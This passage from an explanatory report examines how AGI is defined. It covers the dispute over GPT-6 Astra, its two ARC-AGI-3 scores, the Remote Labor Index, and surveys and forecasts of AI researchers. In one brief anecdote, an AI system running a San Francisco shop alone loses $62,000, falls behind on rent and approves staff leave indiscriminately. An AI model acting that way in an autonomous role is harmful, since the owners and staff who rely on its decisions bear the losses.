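- The expert tier requires gold-medal results at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
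- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues judge that the best models have reached the first two tiers. They do not require the third, because few people would reach it.

Their best point is that critics often demand more of a machine than of any individual person. They argue that made-up facts don't rule out general intelligence, since people have false memories too, and that requiring "instant learning" is excessive. But people who lack a skill can usually acquire it over weeks or months and keep it. Chollet and Hendrycks both treat this kind of learning as central, and general intelligence may still require it even though nobody has every skill.

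Nature published at least two replies. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus wrote one of them and expanded it in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, which disputes both the definition and the factual claims. They argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations and that Chen and colleagues weakened it to high scores on known tests. They add that current models lack persistent goals, struggle with long tasks and depend on people to set up and correct their work. In one experiment they cite, language models often rated news sources much as people did, but gave confident verdicts on thin evidence where people withheld judgment.

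Some of their evidence is already out of date. They discounted AI's mathematical proofs as mostly recombining existing techniques, applied to problems that were sometimes obscure rather than deep. In July, OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks. In September, it disclosed an unreleased model's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the best-known in mathematics. The AGI Society describes that proof as still subject to independent scrutiny. These problems are not obscure, but the results don't show that models are reliable outside mathematics, where an answer may be hard to check.

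In the other reply, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) argues that people and language models are not comparable black boxes. We infer intelligence in people because we have no other explanation for their behaviour, but we do have one for language models, which engineers built to predict the next piece of text. Before calling a system AGI, he would need evidence that this mechanism alone cannot account for the system's behaviour. Probably no machine could meet this standard, because a machine's behaviour always comes from its mechanism. Leon Bergen, a co-author of the Comment, also disputes how much predicting text explains, because researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

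Eryk Salvaggio, writing in Tech Policy Press, similarly rejects the premise that performing the right functions makes a system intelligent. He describes intelligence as an inner state that produces and resolves doubt. Under that definition, no score on a behavioural test could establish whether a system is intelligent.

### The AGI Society's comparison

A week after Astra's launch, the AGI Society assessed the model against tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. The Society used ARC Prize's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games and OpenAI's reported scores, including 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer), 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These results cover particular kinds of work, and there is no accepted rule for using any of them to decide whether a system is AGI.

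The society had no results for Astra on two of the tests, so it relied on results from earlier GPT models. These tests were Turing's imitation game, in which a machine must converse like a person, and the Lovelace Test, in which it must create something its designers cannot explain from its design. The earlier results make it plausible that Astra would do well.

The list also includes Steve Wozniak's coffee test, usually described as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, Nils Nilsson's employment test, which concerns the jobs people are paid to do, and benchmarks for robots and self-driving cars. The AGI Society notes that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions of intelligence. Those gaps support neither side, because Astra may or may not have the untested abilities.

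One set of criteria does have a pass mark. Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and said that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus cited these criteria in his answer to Huang, whom he accused of offering "no evidence and no definitions". The consultancy Forrester, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, replied that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence and that Marcus had changed his standard, since he had already helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. The criticism is partly fair, but the earlier definition doesn't support Huang's claim either, because it requires full marks in ten domains and he offered no score in any of them.

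The society also raises the question of what counts as one system. According to OpenAI, a model more capable than Astra generated the proposed Navier–Stokes proof, and the company then used Astra to formalise and verify the result. Astra does not necessarily have every ability that OpenAI's models have between them.

### Two scores on one benchmark

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a verdict can depend on the test setup. In the standard setup, every developer's model gets the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes it writes. The second setup uses a "provider adapter", which keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. ARC Prize tested Astra in both setups at six levels of reasoning effort, on games it had not fully released to the public.

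| Reasoning effort | Score, standard setup | Score, with adapter | Approximate cost, standard setup | Approximate cost, with adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

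Astra scored almost perfectly at every level of effort when its reasoning was kept. Without it, the score varied widely and the runs cost more, presumably because the model had to work out the same game repeatedly. OpenAI had already made this argument about GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with similar settings. OpenAI's products run with those settings, so a test without them measures something customers don't use.

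ARC Prize keeps the standard setup because it allows a fair comparison between developers and because the foundation believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It now publishes both scores. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the standard setup. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which corrects the site's earlier coverage, gives Astra's score on the standard setup as 62.7%. That is still eight times Sol's score.

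The result also depends on which people Astra is compared with. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of moves among those who completed it, which leaves out everyone who gave up. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than this baseline on 96% of levels. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%, a figure it gave alongside results for the public games. If that estimate also holds for the other games, Astra beat the average tester even in the standard setup, and the choice of setup matters only for the comparison with people who solve the games.

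ARC Prize called the result a "step-function change" but declined to call Astra AGI. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Before any of these results, the organization had said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. Huxiu adds that Astra invents a compact notation for each game and then discards it, so the skill does not build up from one task to the next.

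### Freelance projects and "most economically valuable work"

There is no GDPval result for Astra, but the Remote Labor Index offers some evidence on the definition in OpenAI's charter. It measures the share of real, paid freelance projects on which an AI agent's work is at least as good as the human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. The same results put Astra, the model that prompted the September claims, at about 21%.

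Neither score is "most", even of freelance projects. The index is also more lenient than the charter in one respect, because it counts a tie as a success while the charter requires machines to outperform people. Still, the increase from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months shows that agents can now finish a substantial share of self-contained paid work, and that any verdict based on this index could soon be out of date.

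The share of projects an agent completes can differ widely from the share of economic value it covers. If an agent succeeds on 41 of 100 projects, and those 41 pay $200 each while the other 59 pay $1,000 each, it has completed about 12% of the work by value. If the prices were reversed, the figure would be about 78%. The success rate also doesn't show whether the agent always succeeds at certain kinds of project, which a client could then hand over entirely, or only sometimes succeeds at every kind, in which case someone would have to check everything.

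Freelance projects are also unusual because they come with a brief and end with something to deliver, unlike nursing, plumbing or running a department. Even a score of 100% would therefore leave most of the economy untested. A shop in San Francisco is a small example of work with continuing responsibility. According to Huxiu, an AI system ran it alone and lost $62,000 in the first four months, after falling behind on the rent and approving staff leave indiscriminately. One shop is weak evidence, but it is closer to Suleyman's proposed test of making money over several months than any benchmark score is.

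### Older scores

In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57% on their psychological scale. The most serious weakness was in long-term memory storage. Nobody appears to have published newer scores, and these figures don't directly measure Astra or Fable. Anyone grading newer models would have to decide whether a model that keeps its reasoning during a game has stored anything in the long term.

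DeepMind's Levels of AGI has no recent official rating either. Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?* that the paper's 2025 update still placed current systems at Emerging AGI, one level below Competent. Demis Hassabis, who heads DeepMind, said in early 2026 that AGI "could arrive in 5 years". His company's framework had therefore already applied the label "Emerging AGI" to systems that he did not consider AGI.

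### Disagreements about the definition

Several of the experts who disagree about Astra could accept the same test results and still disagree, because they define AGI differently. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that "We got AGI when we started to have language." He separates generality from skill, arguing that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would be compact and would not have to read the entire internet. He and Agüera y Arcas differ over whether efficient learning is part of the definition.

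Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, expects Astra to fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. Anyone with access to the model can test that prediction. Even if he is right, Chen and colleagues could reply that a general intelligence doesn't have to master everything. Morris and colleagues would be more likely to agree with Walsh, since they accept counterexamples of that kind.

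Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, rejects the claim because she sees no definition or measure stable enough to judge it by. Her objection applies equally to anyone who says that AGI has definitely not arrived. Huxiu goes further and treats the disagreement as proof that Astra is not AGI, arguing that real AGI would end the dispute. That doesn't follow, because people who use different definitions can disagree about any system, however capable.

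### Disagreements about the facts

Other disputes are about what Astra can do, and better testing could resolve them. Marcus, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), was impressed that the model builds symbolic models of unfamiliar games, something he had for years urged developers to pursue. He thinks the key question is how robust that ability is, and he expects many failures on open-ended, real-world tasks. Goertzel told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark.

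Evaluators disagree about how large an advance Astra was. ARC Prize saw a step change. LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the testing companies Artificial Analysis and Vals AI found no major advance overall, although the model stood out in programming and invented fewer facts. Both findings can be correct, because a model can improve enormously at learning new games but only modestly at everything else.

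Whether a system meets a definition of AGI can depend on how reliable it has to be. Huxiu reports that Astra can work independently for about 12 hours if it has to succeed 50% of the time, but for only 70 minutes if it has to succeed 80% of the time. Whether the model is "human-level" at such work depends on which of those rates a competent person would achieve, and the leading definitions of AGI do not specify a success rate.

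## What do researchers say when they are asked what AGI and intelligence mean?

The definitions in the argument over GPT-6 Astra came from a handful of authors and organisations. Few studies have asked larger groups of researchers how they define AGI or related terms, and the two that did so most directly asked about "intelligence" and "AI", not AGI. The researchers' answers show what they look for in an intelligent system, but not which published definition of AGI they would choose.

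Most surveys don't ask researchers what AGI or intelligence means. The forecasting surveys that Sarma and colleagues review ask for the date or probability of a milestone. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, note that a Pew survey on how American adults and experts view AI did not ask respondents how they define the term.

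### The criteria for "intelligence"

Højer and colleagues surveyed researchers in fields that use the word "intelligence", including machine learning, linguistics, neuroscience and psychology. Between November 2024 and January 2025, 303 people completed the questionnaire.

The team started with 72 definitions that Shane Legg and others had collected in 2007. That was far too many for a questionnaire, so the team extracted ten recurring criteria, wrote a short explanation of each, and added three more that respondents could interpret for themselves. The team then asked, "Which of the criteria are relevant for your use of the term 'intelligence'?" and let respondents tick as many as they liked. Later, respondents ticked the criteria that current systems built on large language models, such as ChatGPT, lacked.

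| Criterion | Explanation given (shortened) | Relevant to intelligence | Lacking in current systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Handling new types of data and situations | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability | Making sense of new environments or tasks | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning | Logical inference | 83% | 59% |
| Knowledge acquisition | Gaining knowledge and skills | 79% | 44% |
| Problem solving | Solving specific problems in a familiar domain | 74% | 32% |
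| Planning | Anticipating events and organising actions | 70% | 58% |
| Perception | Extracting and using information from the environment | 63% | 47% |
| Language understanding | None | 57% | 36% |
| Creativity | None | 56% | 50% |
| Goal achievement | Accomplishing defined objectives | 55% | 32% |
| Interaction with environment | Being in a physical or virtual environment | 45% | 43% |
| Consciousness | None | 35% | 63% |
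| Embodiment | Being in a physical environment | 23% | 53% |

The two most popular criteria, generalisation and adaptability, both concern coping with something new, and respondents who ticked one tended to tick the other. That is close to Chollet's view of intelligence, but the list omitted the core of his definition, which is how much experience a system needs to learn a task. It also omitted economic value, so respondents could endorse the approach in OpenAI's charter only by writing it in an optional text box. The 35 who described further criteria mainly mentioned social and emotional traits. Højer and colleagues expect that most respondents would be sceptical of a definition of AGI tied to profits, which is a reasonable inference, but they did not ask respondents about this.

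Højer and colleagues found no significant differences in the choice of criteria by research field, occupation or region. Choices differed slightly by career stage, with postdocs seldom choosing embodiment and students seldom choosing interaction with the environment. The choice of consciousness also varied by career stage, but the team considers that result unreliable because it rests on few people. Some groups were very small (only eight people worked mainly on human-computer interaction), so the tests could have missed real differences.

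Researchers can also choose the same word in a survey and mean different things by it. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) asked its community what a process must have to count as reasoning. About 78% chose the ability to incorporate knowledge and 73% the ability to provide explanations. Only 37% required guaranteed correct results, and 24% a formal system and solver. So two researchers could both make reasoning a criterion of intelligence and still disagree about whether a chatbot's plausible but fallible argument is reasoning.

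The format of Højer and colleagues' questionnaire also imposed some agreement. Respondents could only mark each criterion as relevant or not, although several commented that intelligence is a matter of degree. One called the concept "deeply problematic" because of its origins in eugenics and racism, and considered it abhorrent to rank people by intelligence. This respondent found no way to leave every criterion unticked and chose some "under duress". Another 86 people started the survey but didn't finish it, and many of them left just after the background questions. Højer and colleagues take this as a sign that even interested researchers struggle to specify what they mean by intelligence, although people abandon online surveys for many reasons.

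The sample is also uneven. The team recruited through mailing lists and social media, so it could not calculate a response rate. Most respondents were academics working in north-western Europe or North America, and people with an interest in intelligence were probably more likely to reply.

### Did they consider current systems intelligent?

About 71% of respondents disagreed that current systems based on language models were intelligent, including 31% who disagreed strongly. Only 3% strongly agreed. When asked about future systems based on similar technology, 60% still disagreed. Neither question had a "don't know" option.

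The groups chose much the same criteria for intelligence but differed on whether current systems were intelligent. About 77% of senior researchers disagreed that they were, while 48% of postdocs and 56% of students agreed. Computational linguists were the most sceptical field, with 86% disagreeing, as did 73% of those who gave AI as their main field. Cognitive scientists were more evenly divided, with about 45% agreeing. Since their criteria were similar, the groups probably disagreed about how well the systems met them, or about how much generalisation or reasoning is enough, but yes-or-no questions can't separate these two explanations.

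Respondents also said which of several animals and machines they considered intelligent. Chatbots based on language models came between ants and amoebas.

Only 16.2% of respondents included building technology that would meet their own notion of intelligence among their research goals, compared with 72.5% for adding to scientific knowledge and 58.1% for making something useful. Those who wanted to build intelligent technology were more likely to think that current systems were intelligent, though the association was modest. Optimism about the technology may attract people to the goal, or working toward the goal may make them optimistic.

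A respondent who did not tick an ability as lacking did not necessarily think the system had it. ChatGPT has no body, yet 47% of respondents did not tick embodiment as lacking.

This weakens a comparison that Højer and colleagues make with *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. Those researchers split evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Højer and colleagues think opinion has changed since then, because only 36% of their own respondents listed understanding as something models lack. It may well have changed, but these respondents never had to say whether models understand.

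About 62% of respondents said there was no adequate test of intelligence. Generalisation tests, which include Chollet's puzzles, were the most popular of the tests offered, at 37%.

### What researchers and policy documents mean by "AI"

*Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020) compares how researchers and policy documents define AI in general. Krafft, Young and colleagues surveyed researchers twice in 2019, mainly through international AI mailing lists and lists at leading universities. The surveys had 103 and 112 complete responses, and the analysis covers the 98 and 86 participants who identified as AI researchers or had published at a major AI conference.

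Krafft and colleagues sorted the definitions using a scheme from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook. The scheme classifies definitions by whether they concern thinking or behaviour, and whether the standard is human or "ideal". A program counts as AI under a human standard if it thinks or acts as people do, and under an ideal standard if it reasons correctly or achieves its goals, even if it is nothing like a person. A chess program that wins by checking millions of positions meets the ideal standard for behaviour without thinking as a human player does.

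In the first survey, participants could write their own definition of AI, but only 18 did. Thirteen of those definitions (72%) used an ideal standard. This is weak evidence, especially because the two people classifying the definitions initially agreed on only 56% of them.

In the second survey, which was a better test, Krafft and colleagues offered four ready-made definitions, one of each type, and asked which was best. One of the ideal-standard examples, from Google, described AI as "computer programming that learns and adapts". One of the human-standard examples, from the Alan Turing Institute, described AI as making computers do things that require intelligence when people do them. About 65% preferred an ideal-standard definition, and 66% chose an ideal standard when asked directly which characteristic mattered most. Two further samples, recruited through social media and professional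 contacts, gave similar results. There was no consensus, however, as about a third of researchers preferred a comparison with humans.

In policy documents, by contrast, most definitions of AI emphasised a comparison with human thought or behaviour. Krafft and colleagues examined 40 English-language documents on AI policy and ethics from 2017 to 2019 and found this emphasis in 57% of the definitions. Fifteen of the documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

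As a check, the team counted how many definitions contained the word "human", and found it in 62% of those in the policy documents and 28% of the researchers' own. This check is crude because a definition can use the word without comparing AI to humans. For example, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) definition that Krafft and colleagues recommend to lawmakers mentions "human-defined objectives" but makes no such comparison. The policy documents also don't reflect only lawmakers' opinions, since companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI wrote some of them.

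This difference affects which systems a rule covers. In the first survey, 80% of researchers agreed that automated licence plate readers are an AI-based technology, and 74% said the same of software that compares police booking photos. Earlier research found that city employees did not regard either as AI. If a city required a review of every AI system but its staff thought of AI as something humanlike, the police could keep using both technologies without a review.

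Researchers also thought AI raised problems associated with such everyday systems. About 83% considered oppression and discrimination relevant to AI research and development, and 82% said the same of economic inequality, but only 42% did so for threats to humanity's existence. Krafft and colleagues conclude that defining AI by comparison with humans leads regulators to focus on hypothetical machines rather than those already in use. They prefer the OECD's definition, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set.

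That is good advice for a law about AI in general, but it doesn't help much with advanced AI, because a definition that includes licence plate readers cannot single out the most capable models. Lawmakers worried about those models need another criterion. The claim that human comparisons apply mainly to hypothetical technology is also out of date, now that AI agents match human professionals on a substantial share of freelance projects.

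### What AAAI's members expected of AGI

AAAI asked about AGI in a survey of its community and published the results in March 2025. Alongside the survey, its president, Francesca Rossi, led a panel of 24 experienced researchers who wrote about 17 topics. Of the 475 survey respondents, 67% were mainly academics, 19% worked in corporate research and about a fifth were students. Just over half were in North America.

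According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the report it covers acknowledges that the field has no formal definition of AGI and no agreed criteria for testing it. Arseny Moskvichev, a machine-learning engineer, said in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* that researchers "don't know what we want", so they have no route to AGI and no reliable way to recognise it.

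Even so, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. They may not all have had the same definition of AGI in mind. One might have doubted that larger models would learn as efficiently as people, and another that they would ever replace most workers.

Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* also simplified the result, reporting it as a judgment about large language models by "industry experts". But the question covered current approaches generally, and two-thirds of the respondents were academics.

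The 76% may not describe all 475 respondents either, because people chose which themes to answer. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 31% those on robots and other embodied AI, and 36% those in AAAI's *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If a similar share answered the AGI questions, the 76% is based on roughly 150 to 260 people. Letting people choose their themes could also have affected the results. Of those who chose the embodied AI theme, 75% considered embodiment important for the future of AI research, while only 23% of the researchers surveyed by Højer and colleagues made it a criterion of intelligence. The two surveys asked different questions, but people who chose to answer questions about robots were presumably more enthusiastic about them than most researchers.

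These expectations date from early 2025. The panel wrote that systems struggled with long-term planning, could not learn continuously and lacked structured memory of past events. About 62% of those who answered the reasoning questions thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they work with explicit rules and logic.

AI has advanced a great deal since then, as the recent results on freelance projects and unfamiliar games show. Progress in continuous learning is less clear, since Astra does not use what it learned in one game when it starts the next.

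None of this shows whether the 76% were right. Without an agreed test, nobody can say when their forecast has failed. What counts as scaling up current approaches is also unclear, because developers have added memory, tools and new training methods as well as computing power. Respondents might disagree about whether Astra's explicit models of the games, which impressed Marcus, count as symbolic AI.

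### AGI as a goal

The AAAI survey also asked researchers about their priorities. According to an online summary by Teun van der Weij, 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly, which 23% preferred. He takes this as a sign that researchers do not agree on AGI as the main goal. That may be true, but the options were lopsided, since hardly anyone opposes an acceptable balance of risks and benefits. A researcher who hopes to build AGI safely could also easily have chosen the first option.

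*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues more directly against AGI as a goal. It says that talk of AGI makes it harder to distinguish hype from reality, and that researchers should pursue several specific scientific, engineering and social goals. It proposes supporting and benefiting human beings as the unifying goal, if researchers need one.

Researchers can reject AGI as a goal and still take it seriously. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* found that narrow majorities regarded recent large-scale models as progress toward AGI and thought AGI should concern their field. Most AAAI respondents did not put AGI first, but 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place, according to The Decoder. In the same survey, 82% wanted any AGI that private companies develop to be under public control. Such control would be a drastic legal consequence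 for a company, and it would depend on a category that has no agreed test.

### Will scientists agree that AGI has arrived?

Researchers can doubt the current methods and still expect AGI eventually. Tech Brew (2025) reported another survey of AI researchers, in which 51% said that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed. The question didn't specify a deadline or a method, so this result is compatible with AAAI's 76%.

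Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University in North Carolina, set a date when it canvassed experts and analysts in autumn 2023, 231 of whom answered its questions on AGI. Its report describes AGI as AI that can apply knowledge across a wide range of tasks and is expected to mimic human abilities to learn, reason and understand abstract concepts. The centre asked no open-ended question about AGI, so respondents could not explain what they understood by the term.

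The centre asked whether there would be scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI had been achieved. About 45% of respondents thought this somewhat or very likely, 49% thought it unlikely and 6% didn't know. Respondents were also divided on whether AGI could someday threaten humanity's existence, with 48% considering it likely and 47% unlikely. When asked how they felt about advances in AGI, 37% were more concerned than excited, 17% more excited than concerned, and 39% equally concerned and excited. These percentages describe the people who answered, not experts in general.

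Predicting consensus about AGI is different from predicting AGI. Someone who expected no human-level system this century should have answered "unlikely", but so should someone who expected one by 2035 followed by decades of argument over whether it had reached human level. Readers therefore can't tell from the near-even split how many respondents doubted the technology and how many doubted that scientists would ever agree on what to call it.

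## How do forecasting surveys define AGI, and how much does the wording change the answers?

Researchers who run forecasting surveys almost always write their own definition of AGI, or of something close to it, and give it to every respondent. Seemingly minor changes in wording may move the answers by decades. The clearest example is the 69-year gap between the forecast dates for machines that can do every task and machines that can do every occupation.

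### Why forecasters write their own definitions

Published definitions of AGI, such as those from OpenAI and DeepMind, are too vague for forecasting surveys. Respondents would interpret them differently and give dates for different events.

Forecasts that will be scored later also need an event that an observer can recognise. Sarma and colleagues point out that online forecasting platforms have to set concrete criteria for AGI, which makes the target narrower and easier to reach than most people's idea of it. This probably makes the platforms' dates earlier. In early 2026, the median forecast on one platform, Metaculus, was about 2033 for criteria of this kind.

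Some forecasters choose a milestone that matters to their own argument. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a model that predicts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters tried to link this milestone to the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, but they admit that the required length is unclear.

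### A new term to avoid the old arguments

When Müller and Bostrom surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), they coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They expected some people to object to "human-level intelligence", and they thought that terms such as "AGI" and "singularity" would associate the questionnaire with particular groups or opinions.

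The new term was still ambiguous. One expert wrote back that they couldn't say what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have specified whether "most" meant most professions or the professions that most people work in. A machine that could replace drivers, shop assistants and office clerks might do the jobs of a large share of workers but only a few professions.

They invited four groups and received 170 replies from 549 invitations.

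| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 |

The overall median is the same as the median for the AGI conference participants, who supplied 42% of the replies and whose field is committed to building general AI. The other three groups' medians are eight to ten years later. Using the mean instead of the median shifts the overall date even more, to 2081, because respondents could choose any year up to 5000 and a few very late dates pull the mean up. The median and mean both exclude the seven people who answered "never".

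### Every task or every occupation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, October 2025) provides the best evidence on the effect of wording. It reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. About 15% of those contacted took part.

They kept the term HLMI but made the definition much more demanding: "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider whether the technology was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. Other respondents, given the same instructions, forecast full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply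 than people.

The combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For full automation of labour, the dates were 2037 and 2116. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%, so 2047 and 2116 are not, strictly speaking, the median respondent's dates.

These dates are hard to reconcile. If an occupation is a set of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. The wording is another reason to expect full automation earlier, because it requires only that people *could* build such machines, while HLMI requires machines that can already do the work.

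Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap, but they and their readers have several possible explanations:

- Respondents may think an occupation involves more than its separate tasks, such as coordinating them or taking responsibility for the result.
- Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who expected a war or another AI winter could therefore have given later dates for full automation.
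- Before forecasting full automation, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to go. This may have made them think of the hardest cases.
- Respondents may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or may have assumed that full automation required employers to adopt the machines, despite the instructions. A preprint of the paper, which Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, quotes, mentions both possibilities.

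The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because it was 75 years in the team's 2016 survey and 104 years in 2022. The question about the last occupation to be automated seems the most plausible cause to test first. Researchers could ask a random half of respondents that question before they forecast HLMI. If that half gave much later HLMI dates than the rest, asking the question first would explain part of the gap. If the dates were similar, respondents probably do see tasks and occupations differently.

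### The same definition, asked in two ways

The form of a question can change the answer even when the definition stays the same. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents how likely a milestone was within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. They asked the other half how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the first group's answers put a 50% chance at 34 years and the second group's at 17. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers.

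Psychologists call this a framing effect, a change in people's answers caused by how a question is presented. Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme case, in which members of the public estimated the risk of human extinction from AI. According to Bouchard, the median was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. AI researchers are used to working with numbers and may be less easily swayed, but a 17-year difference shows that framing affects their answers too.

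The dates are also old. Researchers gave them in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, although the journal version appeared two years later. Opinion was already changing quickly. The date for HLMI moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then became 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. Respondents in 2023 expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing mathematical problem. OpenAI has since reported that its GPT-5.6 Sol model solved one such problem, the cycle double cover conjecture, so a survey today would probably produce different dates.

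### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A more recent forecast comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. The panel includes computer scientists, people from the AI industry, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

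This time, the organisers used the term AGI and gave it a detailed definition, which differs from HLMI in almost every respect.

| Choice | HLMI in the 2023 survey | AGI in LEAP's eighth wave |
|---|---|---|
| Which humans? | Human workers | The 90th-percentile professional in each occupation, at 2025 performance |
| How many tasks? | Every task | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation |
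| Does physical work count? | Yes | No |
| At what cost? | Less than human workers | No more than five times the cost of human labour |
| Must the system be on sale? | No, feasibility is enough | Yes |

Each definition is stricter than the other in some ways. LEAP's definition leaves out plumbing and surgery and allows a system to cost more than a person, but it requires a commercial product that outperforms very good professionals. The word "every" also makes it stricter than it looks, because a system that falls short in a single occupation is not AGI. Suppose there are 100 desk occupations with 100 tasks each, and a system passes all but 20 of the 10,000 tasks, or 99.8%. The system is AGI if the 20 failures are spread out, but not if they all fall in one occupation, such as air traffic control, where it would then pass only 80% of the tasks.

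The panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists would *agree* that such a system exists, and the year in which this would happen if it happened at all. The advantage is that the institute can count votes, whereas nobody can test a system on every task in every occupation. But the vote could come years after the system, or never, if panellists disagree about whether it meets the definition. The majority could also be wrong. These problems are milder than those with Elon University's question about scientific consensus, because LEAP's panellists have a definition to vote on.

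A footnote in the same post words the definition differently, as the first year in which a commercial system outperforms the best human on "the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". This version replaces the 90th percentile with the best human and omits the cost limit, the 90% threshold, the requirement to pass in every occupation, and any mention of the panel's agreement. A reader who used the footnote's definition would attach the panel's dates to a different event.

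### Why 2050 is not the date for even odds

The median expert gave an 80% probability that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The post's heading refers to a "median forecast that it will occur by 2050", which is easy to mistake for an unconditional 50% chance of AGI by 2050.

To get the overall chance, a reader has to multiply each conditional figure by 0.8, which accounts for the 20% chance that it does not happen this century.

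| By | Chance, assuming it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 40%. It reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which happens in about 2057 if the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. The superforecasters also gave a median of 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, so their overall chance by 2047 is about 40%.

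These results are approximate because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Take three imaginary experts:

- Ana gives AGI an 80% chance before 2100 and, if it comes, a 20% chance of arriving by 2050. Her overall chance by 2050 is 16%.
- Ben answers 50% and 50%, which gives 25%.
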